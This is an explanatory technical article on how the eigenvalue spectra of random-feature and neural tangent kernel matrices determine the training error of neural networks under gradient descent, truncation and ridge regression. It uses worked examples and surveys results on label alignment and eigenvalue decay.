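# Spectra of random-feature and neural tangent kernel matrices as predictors of training error

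## What are these matrices, and what is their spectrum?

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters until its outputs are close to a set of known answers. How fast the gap closes, and how much of it remains, depends largely on a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its eigenvalues or singular values, from largest to smallest. Researchers have proposed the spectrum, and several numbers computed from it, as predictors of a network's error on its training data. Most of this work concerns the feature matrix of random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) matrix, which covers networks that learn in every layer.

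### The network and its training error

A two-layer network turns an input x into the output

φ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Mσ(w_M·x + b_M).

Each of the M terms is a hidden unit, and M is the width of the network. A unit multiplies the input by its inner weights wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. Common choices are the sine, the hyperbolic tangent and the ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network then adds up the units' results, weighted by the output weights aⱼ. From here on, "inner weights" includes the biases.

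The training data consist of N inputs, each with a target value. Subtracting each target from the network's output at that input gives a vector of N differences, the residual r. The training error is the size of r, usually measured as the squared length ‖r‖² or the ratio ‖r‖/‖f‖, where f is the vector of targets. The ratio equals 1 for a network that outputs zero everywhere.

Gradient descent reduces the training error in small steps. At each step, it computes the slope of the error with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters downhill by an amount proportional to a chosen learning rate. When every weight is trained, the error is a complicated function of the parameters that may have many separate valleys, and gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to end in the deepest one.

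### The feature matrix

A random-feature model avoids this difficulty. It has the same formula, but its inner weights are drawn at random and never change. Each hidden unit is then a fixed function of x, called a feature, and only the output weights need fitting.

The feature matrix A has one row per training point and one column per feature, and its entry in row i and column j is σ(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ). Multiplying A by the vector a of output weights gives the network's outputs at all the training points, so the training error is ‖Aa − f‖², where f is the vector of target values. The nonlinearity σ affects only the entries of A, which are fixed once the weights wⱼ and biases bⱼ have been drawn. The error is therefore a quadratic function of a, and every local minimum is a global one. Minimising it is a linear least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to scattered points, and standard routines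 solve it directly.

Rahimi and Recht proposed random features to save computing time in kernel methods. These learning algorithms compare every pair of data points through a similarity function called a kernel, and the resulting table becomes too large to handle for large datasets. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) replaced the table with a modest number of random features whose inner products approximate the kernel. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, one version of the method took 25 minutes and matched the 2.2% test error of an exact method that had needed 44 hours. Their follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), no longer started from a kernel. It drew the inner weights from any reasonable distribution, without looking at the data, and then fit the output weights. The paper traces this practice back to the perceptrons of early artificial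 intelligence, whose bottom layer also had random connections.

### A worked example

In an example with three training points, x = −1, 0 and 1, the target function is x². The random draw has produced two ReLU features with inner weights 1 and −1, both with bias 1.

| Training point | Feature 1: ReLU(x + 1) | Feature 2: ReLU(1 − x) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
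| x = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle columns are the feature matrix A. Multiplying A by its transpose Aᵀ (A with its rows and columns exchanged) gives a square matrix AAᵀ that compares the training points with one another. Its rows are (4, 2, 0), (2, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 4).

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Here AAᵀ turns (1, 1, 1) into (6, 6, 6), so the eigenvalue is 6. It turns (1, 0, −1) into (4, 0, −4), with eigenvalue 4, and (1, −2, 1) into (0, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 0. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together form a mode. The eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training points, and the eigenvalue measures how strongly the features can produce that pattern. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which are also the nonzero eigenvalues of AAᵀ, so the singular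 values here are about 2.45 and 2.

The modes show what the model can fit. The target vector (1, 0, 1) is two thirds of the level pattern (1, 1, 1) plus one third of the bent pattern (1, −2, 1), with no contribution from the middle pattern. The target coefficients are the components along these patterns when each is scaled to length one, and they equal 1.15, 0 and 0.82. The two features can reproduce the level pattern but not the bent one, so the best fit sets both output weights to 1/3 and outputs 2/3 everywhere. This leaves a squared residual of 2/3, or a relative training error of about 0.58, which further training cannot lower.

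Adding a third feature, ReLU(x), whose column is (0, 0, 1), changes the singular values to 2.54, 2.10 and 0.37. None of them is zero, so an exact fit exists, with output weights −1/2, 1/2 and 2. But one singular value is small, and this weight vector is four and a half times as long as the earlier one.

### Training error and the other kinds of error

The fitted three-feature model is |x|. It equals x² at all three training points, so its training error is zero. At x = 1/2 it returns 0.5 instead of 0.25, an error on new data that is often called generalization error. Approximation error, by contrast, is the distance between the target function and the best function the features could build over the whole interval, regardless of the number of training points. It cannot be zero here because these features make only straight pieces joined at x = 0, while x² curves everywhere.

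Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) use this three-way division in *Automatic Differentiation is Essential in Training Neural Networks for Solving Differential Equations*, because the three errors together bound the distance from the true solution. Training error deserves separate study because theories of the other two often leave it out. For instance, the guarantee in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* bounds the error on new data in terms of the numbers of examples and features, assuming that the fitting step finds the exact minimum. A computer working with finite precision, or a gradient method that stops after finitely many steps, may not find it.

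### Derivatives inside the matrix

Much of the work on spectra and training error concerns differential equations. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents the unknown solution u of such an equation by a network, and training makes the mismatch in the equation small at sample points. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation u″ = f, with u equal to zero at the boundary, the loss is

Σ |φ″(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|² + λ Σ |φ(yᵢ)|².

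The first sum is over points inside the domain, the second is over boundary points, and the constant λ sets the relative weight of the two sums. Training doesn't require values of the solution inside the domain, because the right-hand side of the equation provides the targets there.

When the inner weights stay fixed, this is still a least-squares problem. The equation is linear, so the second derivative of a weighted sum of features is the weighted sum of their second derivatives. The feature matrix simply holds differentiated features: its entry in row i and column j is wⱼ²σ″(wⱼxᵢ + bⱼ). Boundary conditions add rows of undifferentiated features, multiplied by √λ. (The ReLU of the worked example would be useless here, because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink.)

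Differentiation can change the spectrum considerably. For example, the features sin x and sin 2x, evaluated at π/4, π/2 and 3π/4, give perpendicular columns of equal length, so both singular values are 1.41. If the equation takes two derivatives of these features, the first column is multiplied by −1 and the second by −4, and the singular values at the same points become 1.41 and 5.66.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2022) turned this construction into a practical solver, the random feature method, in *Bridging Traditional and Machine Learning-based Algorithms for Solving PDEs*. They split the domain into patches with separate random features on each, and rescaled the terms of the loss to the same order of magnitude. In their tests, PINNs stopped improving at an error of about 10⁻³ regardless of network size, while the random feature method's error fell exponentially with the number of features.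 The local extreme learning machine, a similar earlier method, also combined random features with a divided domain, but they report that it did poorly on more practical problems such as linear elasticity.

A theory of that fast convergence appeared only recently, and it concerns the other two kinds of error. Chen, Luo and Peng (2026), in *A Convergence Analysis of the Random Feature Method for Linear PDEs*, separate the approximation error from the error due to having only finitely many sample points. They prove that with m features and n points, the worst-case squared error in satisfying the equation over the whole domain is at least a constant times the larger of the (m + 1)th and (n + 1)th eigenvalues of an integral operator, which is the counterpart of a kernel matrix for infinitely many points. Adding features therefore cannot make up for a shortage of points, even if the training error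 is zero.

### The neural tangent kernel matrix

When the inner weights are trained too, the outputs are no longer a fixed matrix times the parameters, but a small step in the parameters still changes the outputs by approximately the Jacobian J times that step. J has one row per training point and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one parameter. If the loss is half the squared residual, gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηJᵀr, where r is the residual. The outputs and the residual then both change by approximately J times that amount, which is −ηJJᵀr.

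The NTK matrix G = JJᵀ is N × N, regardless of the number of network parameters. Its entry for two training points is the inner product of the output's gradients at those points, so it measures how much a step that corrects the output at one point also shifts the output at the other. Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) introduces the NTK through least squares because the algebra is the same, with J in place of A. In a random-feature model, J equals A, so G is exactly AAᵀ throughout training.

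For a two-layer network that trains all its weights, the columns of J fall into two blocks. The slopes with respect to the output weights are the features themselves, and so form A. Call the slopes with respect to the inner weights B. Then

G = AAᵀ + BBᵀ.

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Deformed Semicircle Law and Concentration of Nonlinear Random Matrices*, write out the entry for training points i and k, for a network without biases whose output carries a factor 1/√M:

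Gᵢₖ = (1/M) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)σ(wⱼ·xₖ) + aⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)σ′(wⱼ·xₖ)(xᵢ·xₖ)].

The first product comes from the output weights and is often called the conjugate kernel. The second comes from the inner weights and depends on the current output weights through aⱼ².

In the two-feature example, suppose the inner weights and biases train too, both output weights start at 1, and the ReLU's slope at its kink counts as zero. The matrix BBᵀ then has rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Adding it to AAᵀ changes the eigenvalues from 6, 4 and 0 to about 9.36, 6 and 0.64. Gradient descent can now learn the bent pattern, which it could not do by training the output weights alone, but it learns it slowly. Adding BBᵀ can never lower an eigenvalue, because a matrix times its own transpose has no negative eigenvalues.

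The kernel matrix for a physics-informed neural network (PINN) is built the same way. Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020), in *When and why PINNs fail to train*, stack the Jacobian of the network's boundary values on top of the Jacobian of its differentiated outputs, then multiply the stack by its transpose. Their formula holds for any differential operator and any network architecture.

### The fixed-kernel regime

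In general, G changes as the parameters change, so its spectrum at the start of training may not match its spectrum at the end. Training is in the fixed-kernel regime when G stays almost constant. The residual then obeys the same linear equation as in a random-feature model, and each mode of the residual shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the NTK and proved that very wide networks enter this regime. They considered fully connected networks of any depth, with random Gaussian starting weights and a factor of 1/√width in front of each layer's weighted sum. As the hidden widths go to infinity, the NTK at the start of training approaches a deterministic kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. If the activation function is smooth enough, the NTK also stays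 at that limit throughout any fixed stretch of least-squares training. The inner layers still learn in this limit, because each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount but the combined effect of so many units on the output is substantial.

Real networks have finite width, so their NTK matrices differ from the infinite-width limit. For two-layer networks, Wang and Zhu found that the difference at the start of training is of order √(N/M), where N is the number of training points and M is the number of hidden units, under conditions that include nearly perpendicular training inputs. A network therefore needs far more hidden units than training points for the limit to closely approximate even its starting matrix. For PINNs, Wang and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant at infinite width in one model problem, the one-dimensional Poisson equation with a single hidden layer, assuming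 that the parameters and the loss remain bounded during training.

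## How does the spectrum determine training error when the features are fixed?

When the inner weights stay fixed, the kernel matrix G = AAᵀ stays fixed too, and an exact formula gives the training error after any amount of training from the eigenvalues of G and the target coefficients. The formula also holds approximately for networks that train every layer, if their kernel stays nearly fixed during training.

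### Gradient descent, one mode at a time

Since each step of gradient descent changes the residual r by −ηGr, the new residual is (I − ηG)r, where I is the identity matrix. After k steps

rₖ = (I − ηG)ᵏ r₀.

Along an eigenvector, this matrix power reduces to the power of an ordinary number. G is symmetric, so it has N perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N of length one, and every residual is a weighted sum of them. Let cᵢ be the component of r₀ along vᵢ. Because Gvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, each step multiplies this component by 1 − ηλᵢ and leaves the other components alone. Adding up the squared components gives

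‖rₖ‖² = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ cᵢ².

If the output weights start at zero, r₀ equals −f, and cᵢ² is simply the squared target coefficient of mode i.

Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The residual then obeys dr/dt = −Gr, and each component decays as e^(−λᵢt), where t corresponds to ηk. Gradient descent and gradient flow nearly agree when ηλᵢ is small, because 1 − ηλᵢ is then close to e^(−ηλᵢ).

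They part ways when the steps are large. Under gradient flow a larger eigenvalue always means faster learning. With real steps, once ηλᵢ exceeds 2, the factor 1 − ηλᵢ falls below −1, and the component flips its sign and grows at every step. Training is stable only if η is less than 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. (Networks whose kernel can change sometimes survive larger steps.)

The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, and the smallest determines the slowest rate at which the residual can shrink. With η = 1/λ₁, the slowest mode is multiplied by 1 − λ_min/λ₁ at each step, so it takes about 0.69 × λ₁/λ_min steps to halve when λ_min is much smaller than λ₁. The ratio λ₁/λ_min is the condition number of G. It bounds how slowly the residual can shrink for any target, but the residual shrinks at that slowest rate only if it lies entirely along the eigenvector for λ_min.

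In the three-feature model from the earlier worked example, training reduces some components of the error much faster than others. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues of about 6.43, 4.43 and 0.14, so the learning rate η must stay below 0.31. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the three error components by 0.36, 0.56 and 0.986. Ten steps nearly eliminate the first two, but the third takes 49 steps to halve. The third component accounts for about 30% of the target's squared length, so the relative training error after 49 steps is still 0.27, even though an exact fit exists.

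### Fitting the output weights directly

A solver can also compute the output weights directly from the singular value decomposition of A, which is a sum of terms σᵢvᵢzᵢᵀ. The vᵢ are the eigenvectors of G, the zᵢ are perpendicular directions in the space of output weights, and the singular values satisfy σᵢ² = λᵢ. Moving the weights one unit along zᵢ moves the outputs by σᵢ along vᵢ. To reproduce a target coefficient cᵢ (now the component of f along vᵢ), the weights must therefore move by cᵢ/σᵢ along zᵢ. The exact least-squares fit does this for every nonzero singular value.

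Truncation leaves some of them out. The solver keeps the singular values above a threshold and treats the others as zero. *High-precision randomized iterative methods for the random feature method* (2024) describes the usual rule: LAPACK, a standard library for linear algebra, sets the threshold at the largest singular value times a constant that the user supplies. In exact arithmetic, the truncated fit matches the kept components of the target and leaves the rest untouched. The squared residual is then

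‖r‖² = Σ cᵢ² (over the discarded modes) + ‖f_⊥‖²,

where f_⊥ is the part of the target outside the range of A, which no choice of output weights can produce.

In exact arithmetic, keeping another singular vector of the feature matrix never raises the training error, but how much it lowers the error depends on the target. *Rotation-Invariant Random Features Provide a Strong Baseline for Machine Learning* (2023), a study of 3D point clouds, reports that reaching a low training error required keeping a large number of singular vectors, even though the random-feature matrices were approximately low-rank. An iterative solver was faster than computing that many singular vectors.

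Ridge regularisation replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. It minimises ‖Aa − f‖² + γ‖a‖², where γ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the weights move by α along zᵢ, mode i contributes (σᵢα − cᵢ)² + γα² to this sum. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = σᵢcᵢ/(λᵢ + γ), and the part of the target coefficient left unfitted is

γcᵢ/(λᵢ + γ).

Training fits modes with eigenvalues far above γ almost completely and barely fits those with eigenvalues far below it. *Faster SVD-Truncated Least-Squares Regression* (2014) treats truncation as a special case of a more general ridge penalty, in which the kept directions have no penalty and the others have an infinite one.

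All these methods filter the target coefficients, multiplying each cᵢ by a factor that depends only on its eigenvalue and the method's settings. The squared training error is the sum of the squares of these products. The table compares the filters on the three-feature example, with gradient descent starting from zero weights.

| Method | Fraction of cᵢ left in the residual | Setting in the example | Relative training error | Length of weight vector |
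|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0 if λᵢ > 0, otherwise 1 | – | 0 | 2.12 |
| Truncation | 0 if kept, 1 if discarded | two singular values kept | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Ridge | γ/(λᵢ + γ) | γ = 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.13 |
| Gradient descent | (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ | η = 0.1, k = 49 | 0.27 | 1.14 |

Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect here as a ridge penalty. Both leave the weak third mode half fitted and give a weight vector about half as long as in the exact fit.

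Direct solvers, however, can handle much smaller singular values than gradient descent can. The speed of gradient descent along each mode depends on λᵢ = σᵢ². If a singular value is a millionth of the largest, its eigenvalue is only 10⁻¹² of the largest, and with η = 1/λ₁ the error in that mode takes about 7 × 10¹¹ steps to halve. A direct solver divides by σᵢ itself, and double-precision arithmetic handles a ratio of 10⁻⁶ without much difficulty, so a direct solver can still fit the data accurately when gradient descent is too slow to be practical.

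### Tiny singular values and rounding error

Direct solvers are also limited by the size of the weights they need. Fitting a target coefficient of only 0.001 takes a weight of 10⁹ if the singular value is 10⁻¹². Modes with such small singular values are hard to avoid in wide models. *Frames and numerical approximation* (2016) shows that, for redundant sets of functions, the weights of the exact solution generally grow without bound as the set grows. For networks with random inner weights, *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva, 2026) proves under broad conditions that the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix approaches zero as the width increases.

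Large weights would be harmless in exact arithmetic. A computer, however, stores each entry of A with a small relative error, at most the unit roundoff u, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. When the network adds up its features, the weights multiply these errors. Herremans and Huybrechs (2025), in *Function approximation in numerically rank-deficient bases*, bound the result for any weight vector a:

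numerical residual ≤ ‖Aa − f‖ + u(‖A‖_F‖a‖ + ‖f‖).

Here ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The first term is the residual in exact arithmetic, and the second is the penalty for rounding, which grows with the length of the weight vector.

The bound shows when a mode is worth keeping. Discarding mode i adds a component of size |cᵢ| to the residual. Keeping it requires a weight of |cᵢ|/σᵢ, which can add a rounding error of up to u‖A‖_F|cᵢ|/σᵢ. This maximum equals |cᵢ| when σᵢ = u‖A‖_F. When σᵢ is smaller, keeping the mode can raise the training error. For example, suppose ‖A‖_F = 1, σᵢ = 10⁻¹⁸ and cᵢ = 0.001. Discarding the mode adds a component of size 0.001 to the residual, while keeping it requires a weight of 10¹⁵ and can add a rounding error of about 0.1.

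A solver cannot reliably identify such a mode, because it works with the rounded matrix, and rounding replaces the weakest directions with mostly noisy ones. Herremans and Huybrechs call a matrix numerically rank-deficient when its condition number is at least 1/u, because rounding can then completely change some of the directions the matrix represents. They also prove lower bounds of the same form as the upper bound. One of them holds on average under a statistical model of rounding, for weights chosen independently of the rounding errors, so the penalty is not just a result of a loose upper bound.

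Their remedy is a very weak ridge penalty, with √γ on the order of the unit roundoff times the size of the matrix. With this penalty, a stable solver reaches a small numerical error whenever some weight vector of moderate length fits the target well, provided the sample points carry enough information. The fit can therefore be accurate despite a huge condition number if the target lies mainly along directions with large singular values. If a substantial part of the target lies along directions with singular values near or below the rounding level, no choice of weights will approximate it well.

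*Frames and numerical approximation* gives a similar bound for truncation. The error is at most ‖f − Tz‖ + √ε‖z‖ for every weight vector z, where Tz is the function that these weights produce and ε is the threshold. The square root appears because the method truncates the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the functions, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of T. Because of this squaring, a program that forms AᵀA in double precision loses singular values below roughly 10⁻⁸ of the largest, whereas one that decomposes A itself can resolve them down to roughly 10⁻¹⁶.

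### Predicting the error before drawing the features

So far the formulas have used the spectrum of one particular feature matrix. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, derived a prediction that does not require drawing the inner weights at all. They consider ridge regression on N training points with M random features, and minimise (1/N)‖Aa − f‖² + γ‖a‖². For a given draw, the mean squared training error is exactly

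E = (1/N) Σᵢ (γ/(λᵢ + γ))² cᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are now the eigenvalues of AAᵀ/N. This is the ridge filter again.

If M is far larger than N, we can predict E in advance by replacing AAᵀ with its average over random draws. That average is MΦ, where the entry of Φ for two training points is the expected product of a random feature's values at those points. For smaller M, the prediction is inaccurate because the filter is nonlinear, so applying it to the average matrix does not give the filter's average over draws.

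The correction first shrinks the eigenvalues φᵢ of Φ to

μᵢ = (M/N) φᵢ/(1 + δ),

where δ is the positive number that satisfies δ = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ/(μᵢ + γ). Both sides depend on δ, so a computer solves the equation by iteration. The predicted training error is then

E ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ² (γ/(μᵢ + γ))² [1 + μᵢS₁/(1 − S₂)],

with S₁ = (1/M) Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + γ)² and S₂ = (1/M) Σⱼ μⱼ²/(μⱼ + γ)². The cᵢ are now the target's components along the eigenvectors of Φ.

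Both corrections raise the predicted error. Dividing the eigenvalues by 1 + δ has the same effect on the filter as multiplying the ridge penalty by 1 + δ, so a shortage of features acts like extra regularisation. The factor in square brackets accounts for the random variation of A around its average.

To see the size of these effects, suppose that all the eigenvalues of Φ are equal, that there are half as many features as training points, and that γ shrinks to zero. The averaged kernel then predicts a training error of zero. Using the shrunken eigenvalues alone gives a quarter of the target's mean square, and the bracket doubles this to a half. This is correct because the features span a randomly oriented subspace with half the dimensions of the full space, which on average captures half of any target's squared length.

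The proof assumes that γ is fixed and positive, and that the number of points, the number of features and the input dimension all grow at the same rate. The activation function must also be Lipschitz, meaning its slope stays bounded, as it does for the ReLU. The training data and targets need not be random. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) sets up the same kind of analysis, in which only the inner weights are random.

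Louart and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained networks of 512 hidden units to separate sevens from nines, using 1,024 training images, and averaged the results over 100 random draws. With three Lipschitz activation functions, the simulated training error matched the prediction across the range of ridge penalties. The match was slightly less close for non-Lipschitz functions. The simulations took 100 to 500 times as much computing time as the formula.

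*A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features* (Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, 2020) compared a formula of this type with the infinite-width prediction. The features were a cosine and a sine for each random weight vector. On 1,000 MNIST images of threes and sevens, with 250 to 2,000 weight vectors, the infinite-width kernel mispredicted the training error, while the formula matched it. Each entry of the kernel matrix converges to its limit as the number of features grows, but if the number of images grows at the same pace, small errors in many entries can still add up to a large error in the eigenvalues.

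Louart and colleagues also examined the limit as γ approaches zero. If the rank of Φ is below the number of features, the remaining training error is the mean square of the part of the target outside the span of Φ. They recommend designing networks so that Φ has a low rank while its dominant eigenvectors stay well aligned with the target. A low rank alone would not help, because a target outside the span would remain unfitted.

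Their analysis includes a case in which changing the distribution of the inner weights removes the useful eigenvector. The task is separating two classes of Gaussian data that have the same mean but different covariances, with the activation function 1 − t²/2. When the inner weights are Gaussian, Φ has an isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector reflects the class structure. When each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives the same mean and variance, Φ has no such eigenvalue. Adding hidden units does not restore it, because Φ is already the average over all possible units.

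### The same spectrum with different targets

Training error depends on the target even when the spectrum stays the same, because the filters shrink different modes by different amounts. Suppose that G has eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and that gradient descent takes 100 steps of size 1 from zero weights. The first mode disappears after one step. The second shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its initial size, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. The third shrinks only to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, of its initial size, so about 82% of its contribution to the loss remains.

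If the squared target coefficients are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, about 0.8% of the initial loss is left. If the same numbers are in reverse order, about 74% is left, and training would need roughly 2,350 steps to get down to 0.8%. The other filters show the same contrast:

| Method | Loss left, squared coefficients (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | Loss left, squared coefficients (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
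| Gradient descent, 100 steps of size 1 | 0.8% | 74% |
| Ridge, γ = 0.01 | 0.9% | 74% |
| Truncation to two modes | 1% | 90% |

Both columns have the same eigenvalues, so they also have the same condition number, the same effective rank and the same value of any other quantity that depends only on the spectrum. These quantities therefore cannot be used to distinguish a target that is nearly learned after 100 steps from one whose error has barely fallen.

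Whatever the target, the spectrum limits the fraction of the loss left after 100 steps to between 0 and 82%. If the target points in a uniformly random direction, the expected fraction is the unweighted average of the squared filter factors, about 27%. A summary of the spectrum can therefore be a useful predictor when targets are spread over the modes in a similar way across cases. This condition can fail even when the target stays the same, because changing the features usually changes the eigenvectors, and with them the target coefficients, as well as the eigenvalues.

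### True labels and random labels

Comparing correct and random labels on a real dataset tests this dependence. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit randomly labelled images perfectly, but more slowly than correctly labelled ones. The inputs are the same in both cases, so when the kernel is fixed, the kernel matrix and its spectrum are also the same.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the target coefficients to explain the difference. An earlier proof had shown only that the loss shrinks at each step by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ_min/2. That bound is the same for all labels. Arora and colleagues proved that the full sum over modes describes the residual of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network:

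‖rₖ‖ = √(Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ cᵢ²) ± ε.

Here cᵢ is the component of the label vector along mode i, and ε is an error that can be made as small as desired by widening the network and starting from small inner weights. Training changes only the inner weights, and the output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1. The eigenvalues are those of the infinite-width kernel matrix. When all inputs have length one, this matrix depends only on the angles between them.

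The experiment used the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR, a dataset of small colour photographs. Each training set had 10,000 images, scaled to length one. The network had 10,000 hidden units, and gradient descent used all the images at every step with a learning rate of 0.001. The experiment compared three sets of labels: the true ones (+1 or −1 by class), random ones, and worst-case ones that follow the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

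The eigenvalues fell off quickly. The true labels were well aligned with the top eigenvectors, whereas the random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. As the formula predicts, training was fastest with the true labels, slower with the random ones, and very slow with the worst-case labels. The results were similar on both datasets.

Every diagonal entry of this kernel matrix is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2. At a learning rate of 0.001, the residual in a mode with that eigenvalue takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Most modes are slower, since a few large eigenvalues pull the average up. Random labels have most of their squared length in these slower modes.

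The experiment supports the formula in a case the theorem does not cover, because the network is too narrow. The proof requires the width to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of training points. For 10,000 points, that means something like 10²⁸ hidden units, even before the other factors in the condition are included. The network had 10,000 hidden units. The comparison is only qualitative, though. It confirms the order of the three learning speeds and the alignment that explains it, but gives no figure for how far the measured losses deviate from the predicted ones.

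The same coefficients also determine how far the weights must move. In a random-feature model that starts from zero, the squared length of the exact-fit weights is Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ. Arora and colleagues show that the square root of this sum, computed from their kernel, bounds the total movement of the inner weights, up to small corrections. Random labels make the sum larger because more of their length lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Gradient descent is also slow to fit these components, so targets that it learns slowly need larger weights.

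More recent evidence comes from work on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an incidental feature that predicts most of the training labels. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) start from the gradient-flow version of the same formula. They analyse a linear network trained on clustered data and prove that directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. If most examples share an incidental feature, that feature creates large clusters, so the network learns it first.

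In one of their datasets, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a small patch appears in the corner of 95% of the images in the first group but only 5% of those in the second. In a two-layer convolutional ReLU network, the modes with large eigenvalues responded mainly to the patch. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, they responded to the background. Lim and colleagues found a similar alignment in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network. Labels based on the shortcut were more closely aligned with the top modes than the true labels were, although they predicted the correct answers less well. These results are evidence about which part of a target a network learns first, but they don't measure how much training error remains.

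## Why are most of the eigenvalues so small?

Each random feature has its own inner weights, but many of the resulting functions are nearly the same. Two sine waves with similar frequencies, or two ReLUs with nearby kinks, take almost equal values at every training point, so their columns in the feature matrix A are nearly equal. The features produce a few broad patterns strongly. They can produce other patterns only through the small differences between nearly equal columns, and those patterns are the modes with small eigenvalues.

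### Smooth features crowd into a small space

If w is between −1 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 9 matches the feature sin(wx + b) to within 1/10!, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷, on the interval from −1 to 1. Such polynomials have only ten coefficients, so all the columns of A lie close to the same ten-dimensional space, however many features there are. For N training points and M features, the eleventh singular value is therefore at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ × √(NM). The largest singular value is usually a sizeable fraction of √(NM), which makes it more than a million times larger than the eleventh. The corresponding ratio between eigenvalues of the kernel matrix G is the square of this, or more than 10¹².

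Ming and Yu (2026) use this kind of argument to prove a theorem in *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions*. They approximate all the columns in a common low-dimensional space, and the approximation error bounds the remaining singular values. The theorem covers inputs of any dimension d and matrices whose features have passed through a second-order differential operator. Suppose the inner weights stay within a fixed range. Then, for any sufficiently large q, the singular values from about position 3q ln(15q) onwards are at most a constant times √(NM) exp(−aq^(1/d) ln q) for sine and cosine features. For tanh features, the last factor is exp(−a′q^(1/d)). Both a and a′ are positive constants.

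The constants in the bound are very conservative. In one dimension, a is about 0.01, so the exponential factor reaches 10⁻¹⁶ only near position 16,000, whereas the Taylor argument for low-frequency sines gives that level before position 20. The bound is more useful for showing how the decay depends on dimension. A polynomial of degree 9 has 10 coefficients in one variable but 92,378 in ten variables, so features of many inputs can differ in far more ways, and their singular values fall more slowly.

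If a low-dimensional space captures every feature to high accuracy, most of the singular values are small, but the features can also reproduce smooth targets to high accuracy. Ming and Yu attribute both the random feature method's fast convergence and its huge condition numbers to this low-dimensional structure.

### Decay rates for ReLU features

Low-degree polynomials cannot closely match the kink in a ReLU, so its spectrum falls more slowly. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) derives the rate for the Gram matrix whose entries are integrals of products of pairs of features over the whole domain. A rescaled AᵀA converges to this matrix as the training points fill the domain, so its spectrum approximates that of G up to scale.

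In one dimension the features are ReLU(x − b), with biases b spread over the interval from −1 to 1. When there are many features, the Gram matrix acts like an integral operator with kernel

𝒢(b, b′) = ∫ ReLU(x − b) ReLU(x − b′) dx.

Differentiating a ReLU twice leaves a spike at its kink. Four derivatives of 𝒢 therefore leave a spike at b = b′, and the eigenvalue equation for a mode φ with eigenvalue μ becomes

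φ = μφ⁗.

Differentiating a wave of frequency ω four times multiplies it by ω⁴, so μ must equal 1/ω⁴. The same equation and boundary conditions describe the vibrations of a diving board, clamped at one end and free at the other. As k grows, the kth mode soon looks almost exactly like a sine or cosine. Its frequency is roughly kπ/2, so its eigenvalue falls as k⁻⁴. The first eigenvalue is about 39 times the second and 64,000 times the tenth.

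For M evenly spaced biases, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are close to Mμₖ/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition number grows at least as fast as M³, and they cite an exact calculation for even spacing that gives M⁴. They prove the k⁻⁴ rate for random biases too, if the biases have a smooth density bounded away from zero.

The small eigenvalues come from using ReLUs as the basis, not from the space of piecewise linear functions they span. Hat functions, the tent-shaped functions of the finite element method, span the same space as ReLUs with the same kinks. But each hat overlaps only its neighbours, and on an even grid the condition number of the hats' Gram matrix stays bounded as the number of hats grows.

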